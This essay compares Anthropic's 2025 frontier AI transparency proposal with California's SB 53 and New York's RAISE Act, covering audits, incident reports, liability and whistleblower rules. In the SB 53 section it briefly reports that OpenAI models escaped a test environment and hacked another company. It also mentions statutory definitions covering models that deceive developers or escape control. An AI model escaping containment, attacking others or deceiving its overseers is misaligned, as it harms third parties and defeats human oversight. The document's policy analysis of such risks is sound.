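# What Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal for frontier AI left out, compared with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

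## What Anthropic proposed in 2025, and the two state laws that followed

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A small number of companies build them, and lawmakers usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. On 7 July 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, proposed that the law require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, by which it meant models helping with weapons of mass destruction or doing serious harm while acting on their own. The proposal consists of a blog post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), and a two-page outline of legal provisions, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*.

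Critics thought Anthropic's proposal demanded too little. They objected that it left out, or included only in part, four duties: independent audits, reports of serious incidents to a public authority, liability for harm, and compulsory testing before a model's release. California and New York have since enacted transparency laws for the same companies, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. We can test the critics' complaint against these laws because legislators in both states had to decide about the same duties when writing binding rules. Illinois now has a frontier AI law as well, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares it with the other two.

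### The setting in mid-2025

California had already considered a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. According to *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025), it would have required developers to write safety and security protocols before they began to train a model, and to be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to third-party auditing. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee the field.

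The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that California needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, but he would not accept a scheme that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributed the veto to the technology industry's objections, and both explanations may be true. Newsom then convened academics and other experts as the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 1047 had included audits and a mandatory risk assessment before release, two of the four duties that critics later said were missing from Anthropic's proposal.

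Federal lawmakers were debating whether states should regulate AI at all. A budget bill in Congress contained a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed only days before Anthropic published its proposal. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, and its removal left the states free to act. Axios, which covered the proposal the day it appeared, described the Trump administration as focused on AI competition and uninterested in strict regulation, and called transparency a light-touch approach to policy.

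### The two-page text

The text is an outline for a bill, with numbered headings, and most provisions are a line or two long. Its four parts cover scope, duties before deployment, transparency and enforcement.

The framework applies only to companies that develop frontier models. Anthropic proposed to identify them by a combination of thresholds for computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, annual revenue and research and development (R&D). It gave no figures for these thresholds and did not specify how they combine, so a company could not tell from the text whether it must cross all five or only some. A separate clause exempts start-ups and very small companies, using a threshold for either revenue or total R&D spending. A company large enough to meet these criteria is a covered developer.

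The central duty is to develop and follow a Secure Development Framework (SDF), which a covered developer must do before it deploys a model. The SDF is the company's written plan for assessing and reducing "unreasonable" catastrophic risks from its models. On a natural reading of "follow", a company that published a sound plan and then ignored it would be in breach.

The proposal defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and significant harm from models that act autonomously against the intent of their developers and users. It sets no threshold for deaths or monetary damage, and it does not define "unreasonable". It also does not list cyberattacks as a category, so an attack that a human hacker directs with a model's help seems to fall outside the definition.

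Seven minimum standards then govern the SDF:

1. It identifies the models to which it applies.
2. It describes how the company plans to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, including standards, evaluations of a model's capabilities, and mitigations.
3. It sets out how the company may change it.
4. It names a corporate officer with primary responsibility for compliance.
5. It describes how employees can raise concerns about the SDF, and how the company protects them from retaliation.
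6. The company confirms separately, before deployment, that it has implemented the SDF and the related policies.
7. The company keeps copies of the SDF and its updates for at least five years.

Only the second standard concerns how a company handles danger, and it leaves the choice of tests and safeguards to the company. The others create records and a person to hold responsible, which helps investigators after the fact. With five years of dated versions, a prosecutor could establish what a company had promised when it released a given model. The fifth standard requires the company to describe protections for whistleblowers but does not create any.

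The transparency section requires a covered developer to publish its current SDF on a website it controls. When the developer deploys a new model or adds a substantial new capability to an existing one, it must also publish a system card, which summarises how it tested the model, what the tests found and what safeguards the SDF required. The developer must also publicly self-certify that it complies with its SDF.

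Anthropic's proposal lets a company redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the security of the model. The company must briefly mark each omission in the public version and justify it. Confidential business information is a broad category, and the two state laws don't include it in their redaction clauses, which protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security and allow for other legal obligations. A more basic limit is that Anthropic's proposal requires disclosure only to the public. No government body receives the full SDF or system card, so nobody outside the company would necessarily see the redacted material.

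The last part, on enforcement, is three lines long. It bans intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance with the SDF, and it allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties for "material violations". Companies get a 30-day right to cure, which means they can avoid the penalty by correcting a breach within that time. The text doesn't set the amount of the penalty or explain how a company would cure a false statement that others had already relied on.

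### What the blog post adds

The figures that people quote from the 2025 proposal come from the post. Anthropic gave annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or R&D or capital expenditure on the order of $1 billion a year, as examples it had discussed internally. It invited start-ups to comment on the level and wanted periodic reviews. A legislator who adopted only the two-page text would have had to find numbers elsewhere.

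In the post, Anthropic also argued for keeping the law light. It expected agreed safety standards and thorough evaluation methods to take "months to years" to develop, and it offered transparency as an interim step. It argued that rigid government standards would do harm in the meantime because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It did not want regulation to slow medical research, public services or national security work. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had already published safety plans of this kind, so a statute would mostly make an existing practice mandatory. The practical benefit would be to prevent companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. Anthropic also said the published documents would give policymakers evidence for judging whether further regulation was warranted.

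In a piece of legal reasoning that appears only in the post, Anthropic put the ban on false statements under the heading of whistleblower protection. Existing California law protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a disclosure reveals a violation of law, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). If a company breaks no law when it misstates its safety practices, an employee who reports the misstatement may have no protection. Making such misstatements unlawful would bring those reports under the existing protection.

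The post and the text differ in places. Only the text includes the attorney general, the civil penalties and the right to cure. In the post, Anthropic wrote that enforcement should concentrate on companies guilty of "purposeful misconduct", which suggests a law against lying. The text includes a duty to follow the SDF and penalties for material violations in general, so it can be read more broadly, as also penalizing an honest company that neglects its own plan. The two also differ on what companies may redact from system cards. The post mentions only information that could compromise public safety or the safety and security of the model, while the text adds business secrets. On both points, the text is the better guide to what a legislature would have enacted, because Anthropic drafted it as law.

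### The four disputed duties

The text treats the four duties that critics singled out very unequally:

| Duty | What the text contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Nothing; the company certifies its own compliance | Any check by an outside party |
| Incident reporting | Nothing | Any duty to tell an authority about a serious event |
| Liability | Civil penalties for material violations, which an attorney general may seek, with a 30-day right to cure | Any provision on compensating victims |
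| Testing before release | A duty to have and follow an SDF before deployment, and to summarise tests and results in a system card | Any particular test, and any result that would bar release unless the company's own plan contains one |

In an independent audit, as the term is used here, an outside party with no conflicts of interest checks whether the company does what its safety plan promises. Outsiders conducting a third-party evaluation instead test a model's abilities or safeguards, and may learn nothing about the company's conduct. Anthropic's text requires neither, though a company could choose to include either in its SDF.

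Liability can mean a civil penalty, which is paid to the state for breaking the rules, or tort liability, which is a duty to compensate people harmed by one's wrongful or negligent conduct. Tort liability exists under ordinary law whether or not an AI statute mentions it. Anthropic's text would leave that law unchanged and would not create a private right of action, which would let individuals sue over a breach of the statute itself.

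### Anthropic's later statements

On 8 September, two months after its proposal, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a bill that covered more than the proposal did. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" that in its view had plagued SB 1047. It listed among the bill's achievements a duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but wrote that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had reached consensus. It warned that the bill's threshold of computing power might miss some powerful models, and suggested that developers should give more detail about their tests and mitigations and that regulators should have the power to update the rules. It did not suggest adding independent audits or compensation for victims.

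In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 came into force, Anthropic described its July proposal as "a framework for federal legislation". This was narrower than the original post, in which the framework could apply at the federal, state or international level. Anthropic restated the core tenets as a public SDF, system cards at deployment, whistleblower protection, flexible standards, and application only to the largest developers. The list omits audits and incident reporting. The second omission is more striking because, a few paragraphs earlier, Anthropic had commended SB 53 for including incident reporting. But Anthropic introduced the tenets as what its framework "includes", so the list may not be complete, and the omission is weak evidence that the company opposed a federal reporting duty.

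The December version went further than July's on one point. Anthropic now wanted to make it explicitly illegal for developers to punish employees who raise concerns about breaches, whereas the two-page July text had only required companies to describe their protections. The same post announced Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company would use to comply with SB 53. The framework covers offensive cyber capabilities and sabotage by AI systems as well as CBRN threats and loss of control, and describes how the company protects its models and responds to safety incidents. It was therefore already broader than the plan Anthropic's own proposal would have required. In June 2026 the company published a second, stricter proposal for federal law, its Advanced AI Framework.

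### California's SB 53

SB 53 is older than Anthropic's proposal, but its transparency requirements were added only afterwards. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, the bill dates from 7 January 2025. It originally covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, and the state Senate passed that version by 37 votes to none in May. The vote is therefore weak evidence of support for the later requirements.

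On 9 July, two days after Anthropic's post, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments to SB 53 that would make the largest companies disclose their safety practices, and credited the recommendations of the governor's working group. There is no evidence that the amendments were modelled on Anthropic's text, despite the close dates, and the working group's June report is enough to explain them. The amended bill included incident reporting from the start, which Anthropic's text did not, and a committee soon proposed adding annual independent audits from 2030.

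Over the summer the sponsors narrowed the bill in some respects "to address opposition concerns", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September. They dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to redefine by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. This process is slower than the one Anthropic had in mind when it asked for regulators who can update the rules.

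The Assembly passed the final version of SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, according to the legislative tracking service PolicyRisk. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that the Senate concurred by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law's formal name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which lawyers often shorten to TFAIA.

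The law has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, which must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", California's name for what Anthropic called an SDF. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model and report critical safety incidents, which the statute defines mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers.

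SB 53 is close to the 2025 proposal in structure. Both require a published plan and a document for each model, allow limited redactions, ban misleading statements, and let the attorney general seek penalties. SB 53 goes beyond the proposal in a few places, chiefly by adding incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, confidential summaries of the risks from models a company uses internally, and direct protection for certain employees who report dangers. It also overrides local ordinances on the subject adopted since the start of 2025, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

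OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The request came after OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face without triggering any disclosure rule (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI published its request on 21 August 2026. The legislative session ended on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, so both houses had ten days to pass a bill. No enacted amendment has come to light. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, was still discussing the choices California faced in implementing the act. The text that Newsom signed is therefore most likely still the law in December 2026.

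### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has a more complicated history, and much of what people wrote about it in 2025 describes a text that will never take effect. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* gives these dates. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, a month before Anthropic's proposal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to amend it in the new year, through what New Yorkers call a chapter amendment. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* lists the amendment as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

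Lawyers who summarised the deal at the time expected limited changes. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* listed a revenue test in place of the old cost thresholds, lower penalties and a new oversight office, and otherwise described the June bill's duties as though they would remain. The amendment went further. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the whole article that Hochul had signed and replaced it with a new one, mostly in the wording of California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says, though, that several important provisions of the original survived.

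The effect on coverage was large. As A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) explained, the version signed in December turned on what a company had spent on computing, and it also reached models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the knowledge or output of a larger one. The new text has no such rule. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), the codified wording, now matches California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk almost word for word. The successive versions compare as follows:

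| Version | Models | Companies with the fullest duties | Scale of harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Several thresholds, without figures | Examples only: revenue of about $100 million, or R&D or capital spending of about $1 billion a year | No figure |
| SB 53 in committee, July 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $100 million | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
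| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| RAISE as signed, December 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distilled models that cost over $5 million | Over $100 million in total computing costs | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
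| RAISE as amended, March 2026 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |

Both states set a higher revenue threshold than the one Anthropic gave as an example. A developer with sales of $300 million a year would have been well above the figure in Anthropic's blog post, but neither state would count it as large. The difference is greater for a laboratory that spends billions on research before it has much to sell. Anthropic's alternative test, based on R&D or capital spending, would cover such a company. In California and New York, it would owe only the lighter duties of a frontier developer, which don't include writing or publishing a safety plan, unless a wealthy affiliate lifted the group's revenue over the threshold. The 2025 proposal was potentially stricter in this respect, although its figures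 were only examples.

The states define catastrophic risk more precisely than Anthropic does. A model must contribute materially to harm on the scale shown in the table, in a single incident, in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition also would often not cover an attack that a human directs. But it does explicitly include autonomous cyberattacks, which Anthropic's wording may or may not cover.

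New York kept some features of its own. The amended act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state, with an exception for academic research at accredited New York universities. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can make rules under it.

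The RAISE Act also sets up a registration system, which neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's proposal includes. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must name contacts and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns five per cent or more of it. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change. Large developers share the cost of running the office.

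The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone, while California's law has been in force for almost a year. The codified article, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), carries a revision date of 3 April 2026, a week after Hochul signed the amendment, and no later change is known. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the new office had opened registration and that Attorney General Letitia James had announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November.

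## Whether disclosure is enough as a first step

Anthropic called its 2025 proposal "a practical first step", so it makes more sense to ask whether disclosure is a good place to begin than whether it would be enough forever. The case for beginning there has four premises:

1. Methods for evaluating models go out of date within months.
2. Detailed legal rules would therefore lock in poor practice.
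3. Published safety plans and test results would give lawmakers evidence about whether to regulate further.
4. Lawmakers would have time to act on that evidence.

Anthropic stated the first three in its July post. It left the fourth implicit, but the argument fails without it, because evidence that arrives too late to use helps nobody. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already made much the same case in an op-ed against the federal moratorium on state AI laws. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that a legal duty to disclose would let the public and legislators follow improvements in capability and decide whether they needed to do more.

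### How commentators received the proposal

In July 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, considered the proposal the bare minimum, a set of requirements that would place almost no burden on responsible companies. He thought it was far from enough but would have been glad to see it enacted, since the alternative was no law. His specific complaints were fairly minor. He preferred to identify large developers by capital spending, and he noted that companies were already gaming the definition of deployment. He also thought the 30-day right to cure was generous, though workable in most cases. In this assessment, he did not call for audits, incident reports or compensation for victims.

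Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic's Transparency Framework* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed the proposal for moving the debate from whether to regulate AI to what the rules should be. This is weak evidence because it comes from a marketing firm's blog post that quotes ARI second-hand. The post itself considered the proposal better than nothing, but said it relied too much on self-certification, let companies redact almost anything, and would favour the leading companies. The post also mistook the proposal's civil penalties for a criminal standard.

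*Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025), from the newsletter Last Week in AI Policy, called the proposal "very light on detail" and added that Anthropic had designed it that way. None of these commentators, who were all discussing the 2025 proposal itself, raised all four objections about missing duties. Other critics later raised some of those objections about SB 53, disclosure laws in general or Anthropic's conduct.

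### Whether rules would go out of date

The premise about evaluation methods has held up reasonably well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, expanded its set of software tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, according to the news summary in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. METR said the new method left the long-run trend unchanged, so the older measurements kept some of their value. The same summary covered a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, on a workshop about AI systems that do AI research. Experts there disagreed about how fast such research would accelerate and said existing benchmarks could not accurately predict it. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026) still described evaluating and governing frontier AI as a young discipline.

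But Anthropic proposed new legal duties in the same document. The immaturity of evaluation methods gives Anthropic a good argument against prescribing tests, but a poor one against requiring audits or incident reports. A statute that named a particular test in 2025 might well have required the wrong test by 2026. An auditor checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, however, mainly needs the company's plan and records. Even without a settled science of evaluation, a company can report that its model was stolen or that people have died. Liability falls somewhere in between, because a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care has to consider which tests were available at the time.

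The worry about lock-in has a similar limit. Amodei later warned that overly prescriptive legislation could become "safety theater", in which companies take required steps that protect nobody. A sympathetic article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that many state and federal bills treat AI as a static technology and that their definitions may not cover models built a few years from now. Even critics of Anthropic's approach concede that laws are hard to repeal.

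Legislators can avoid much of this by keeping technical detail out of the statute and letting a regulator update it. Anthropic asked for this when it endorsed SB 53, and New York has since given its new office such a power. ARI (2026) has proposed a federal version, in which every covered developer's published framework must meet minimum standards for adequacy. The standards could set goals, such as a stated limit on acceptable risk, and leave the choice of tests to companies. The regulator would need expert staff, and lawmakers would have to trust it with open-ended powers. Still, Anthropic's request shows that a legislature doesn't have to choose between rigid tests and disclosure alone.

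A disclosure law can also go out of date. Within five months of the July proposal, Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 covered more kinds of danger than the proposal's definition of catastrophic risk. A legislature that had adopted that definition would soon have needed to amend it.

### What published plans tell lawmakers

Some evidence already exists about what companies write when they publish safety plans. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, developers promised to do voluntarily what Anthropic later wanted the law to require. Twelve of them published a plan, but six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, did not. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve plans against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

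The researchers, all from SaferAI, grouped their criteria under four equally weighted dimensions. They scored each company on each criterion, 780 scores in all, from 0% where the plan did not mention the matter to 100% where its treatment was exemplary. A firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three dimensions and another did it for governance, and two colleagues then checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if, on every criterion, it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve plans.

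| Dimension | What the criteria look for | Median score | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to classify known risks, find new ones and model how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
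| Risk governance | Responsibility for decisions, oversight, audit and openness | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 51% |

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. None committed to a process for finding unknown kinds of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

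The scores compare companies' written commitments with a deliberately demanding standard, so 18% doesn't mean that a company controls 18% of its risks. Stelling and colleagues took the standard from industries with decades of practice, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Because they judged only whether a plan contained a commitment, a company could score well with a badly designed process, or poorly while doing careful work that it had not written down. The scoring involved judgment, although the team published its reasons for every score. The study also has two awkward connections. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, was the lead author of the earlier paper that supplied the criteria, and SaferAI had helped to write the plan of G42, which finished third. Anthropic's score is based on its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

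A more important limit is that companies wrote these plans voluntarily, so the scores don't show what they would write under a legal duty. The scores do show that publication, and any embarrassment it caused, had not been enough to produce detailed plans. Anthropic's proposal would have added only a little pressure to improve their content. It would have required every covered developer to name an officer responsible for compliance, which might have helped, since only Anthropic's plan described anything like an executive risk officer. It would also have stopped covered developers from dismissing whole categories of danger, as Cohere did with radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks. But a company could have met all seven of the proposal's minimum standards without stating how much risk it would accept or letting an auditor see its records.

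Making the plan legally binding might even encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic now has two such documents, its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for California. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the compliance framework was weaker and put no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin was criticising Anthropic's conduct and a draft federal bill it had circulated, not the July 2025 proposal. Amodei replied with a list of decisions the company had made to its own disadvantage, including its support for SB 53. One company's documents cannot establish a general rule, but a developer that the state can fine for breaking its published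 plan has a clear incentive to word that plan vaguely.

Disclosure is still useful as evidence. The scoring study was possible only because twelve companies had published their plans, and it shows legislatures what at least one developer already considers feasible. The results are most encouraging on governance, where combining existing practices would yield a score of 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while analyzing frontier AI risks may depend on methods still under development. That supports Anthropic's caution about technical standards, but it also suggests that lawmakers did not need to wait for more disclosure before requiring measures such as audits and clear responsibility.

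The larger gap is between what companies promise and what they do. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Its draft safety plan had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities. The final plan, published in August, omitted the thresholds. Under Anthropic's proposal, a covered developer that left out the system card would have broken the law, which counts in the proposal's favour. But anyone could see that the card was missing, whereas outsiders have no comparable way to notice if a published card misdescribes the company's tests. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent auditing, outsiders cannot distinguish good practice from good documentation.

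California's working group on frontier AI models had already suggested a way to deal with this. In its final report of June 2025, the group paired disclosure by companies with outside verification and a system for reporting adverse events, an approach it called "trust but verify". The combination matters because a company decides what goes into its own safety plan but has less control over what an independent reviewer finds, and less still over whether something goes wrong. Lawmakers who receive all three kinds of information can compare them. The group was advising California on its laws in general, not responding to Anthropic, whose proposal came out a few weeks later.

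Anthropic had welcomed the group's earlier draft, describing transparency as a "low-cost, high-impact" way to build evidence and mentioning that it used third-party testing itself. It observed that the law did not require frontier developers to have a safety policy, even one of their own choosing. Its July proposal would have filled that gap, but it left out verification and adverse-event reports. California later required the reports but not audits. Disclosure does produce evidence, but Anthropic's version would have given lawmakers only the evidence that companies control most easily.

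### Whether there is time for a second law

In January 2026 Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, including loss of human control, bioterrorism, authoritarian takeover and economic collapse. On loss of control, he wrote that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", and gave SB 53 and the RAISE Act as examples. He said binding rules, such as mandatory testing, could follow once policymakers had better evidence. He insisted that the search for evidence be honest enough to reveal a lack of danger as well, a condition that Lawfare's article specifically praised.

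Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer the same month, argued that these proposals did not fit the essay's own forecast. Amodei expected "powerful AI" (systems that outperform leading human experts in most fields) within one or two years. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Hashim asked why anyone would expect binding rules in less than one year if a light transparency law took that long. He was criticising the essay's sequence of transparency first and binding rules later. The July 2025 proposal has the same sequence, so his objection applies to it too.

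How strong the objection is depends on when we start counting. Amodei forecasts that powerful AI will arrive between January 2027 and January 2028. For several periods in the history of the state laws, the table shows when a second law would arrive if a period of the same length began in January 2026.

| Period | Length | End date if repeated from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release to the signing of SB 53 | 34 months | November 2028 |
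| Introduction of SB 1047, the vetoed bill, to the signing of SB 53 | 19 months | August 2027 |
| Passage of the RAISE Act to its taking effect | About 18 months | July 2027 |
| Wiener's transparency amendments to the signing of SB 53 | Under 3 months | April 2026 |

Hashim's count, which starts from the release of ChatGPT, is the most pessimistic and puts a second law ten months after the latest date in Amodei's forecast. That starting point is early, because almost nobody was asking for a frontier safety law then. Counting from SB 1047 puts a second law within the forecast period, which could be before or after powerful AI arrives. The shortest period shows that legislators can move in weeks when a text is ready, but by then they had been arguing about the subject for well over a year. None of these figures includes the time that companies need to publish their documents and that officials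 need to study them. Hashim's three years may be too pessimistic, but his conclusion that the timing is very tight still holds.

His argument also depends on Amodei being right about the technology. The same issue of Transformer quoted the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who said that people around him had been saying since 2017 that artificial general intelligence was two years away. A lawmaker who agrees with Ding can consistently begin with disclosure and wait for the results. That position is much harder for Anthropic to defend, because in its response to the California working group's draft it repeated its prediction that powerful AI could arrive "perhaps as early as the end of 2026". Anthropic published its proposal in July 2025, less than 18 months before that date. In that time, a legislature would have to pass a disclosure law, companies would have to comply, officials would have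 to read the results, and the legislature would have to act again. Neither the post nor the two-page text set a deadline for the second step or named a finding that would trigger it.

The federal government was slow to take even the first step. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) raised the question of how many ideas from AI companies would make it into the Trump administration's forthcoming AI Action Plan. When the plan appeared, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that it regretted the plan did not do more on transparency. In August 2026, more than a year after Anthropic's proposal, Congress was still considering bills. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reported that three states had by then enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks, while the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified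 criteria". If that description is accurate, the federal government began to intervene before it had any disclosure law, and without the public evidence that was supposed to come first. Anthropic had changed its own position in June, saying that transparency alone was no longer sufficient, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

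Hashim also objected that Amodei kept moving between two defences of transparency, that it was prudent while knowledge was limited and that it was the most politicians would accept. Anthropic relied on the first in its July post. The second may have been better, because the administration had little interest in strict rules and a modest law that can pass is worth having if it leaves room for a stronger one. This is close to Mowshowitz's reason for wanting the proposal enacted.

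Whether a disclosure law leaves room for a second step depends largely on preemption. In his op-ed against the moratorium, Amodei suggested that states adopt narrow disclosure rules that would give way once Congress set a national standard. Under that arrangement, a federal disclosure law could displace the state laws and leave only Congress able to go further, even though only state legislatures had passed disclosure laws by August 2026.

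## Independent audits

People use the word "audit" for several different checks on an AI developer. For example, a company's safety plan might promise to test each new model, before release, for its ability to help with biological weapons. In self-certification, the company announces that it has followed the plan. In a third-party evaluation, outside specialists put their own questions to the model and report how much it helps. In an independent audit, the auditor asks for records showing who ran the company's own test, when, on which version of the model, and what the managers did with the result.

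An evaluation can be favourable when an audit isn't, and vice versa. Evaluators might find a model harmless even though its developer skipped half the tests in its plan, while auditors might confirm that a developer fully followed a plan too weak to catch anything. An audit of conduct therefore can't show that a model is safe, but it can show whether the company's account of its own behaviour is true, and a disclosure law depends on that account.

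In the 2025 proposal, Anthropic asked only for self-certification. It didn't specify who must sign a company's statements or what evidence must support them. The proposal's five-year retention rule covers the SDF and its updates but not test records, so a company could apparently discard the documents an investigator would most want.

### How anyone would discover a false certificate

Outsiders have no way to check a certificate's statements about events inside a company. The proposal's ban on false statements is meant to make up for this, but it deters lying only if companies expect to be caught, and that depends on an employee who knows what happened and is willing to report it.

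Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, a newsletter from early September 2025, made the same complaint about California's bill, which had just lost its audit clause. It predicted that catching a company in breach of its safety commitments would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers. The complaint applies more strongly to Anthropic's proposal, which doesn't require companies to send anything to a public authority.

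In *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, Bennett (2025) compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. The comparison is a little unfair, because a developer that certifies falsely would break the law, unlike a student who marks generously. The truth can also emerge when researchers test a released model and get results that contradict its system card, or when a lawsuit forces a company to hand over internal documents. But these discoveries come after release, and a lawsuit usually comes after someone has been hurt. An insider is the main hope for exposing a breach before it harms anyone.

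### Whistleblowers as a substitute for auditors

All this makes the rules that protect employees very important. Anthropic's proposal lets the company decide what those protections are, so a plan that offered staff an internal email address and a promise of fair treatment would seem to satisfy the wording. For any further protection, employees would depend on existing law, which the ban on false statements was partly meant to make applicable.

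SB 53 creates its own protections for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities, even if they break no rule, pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

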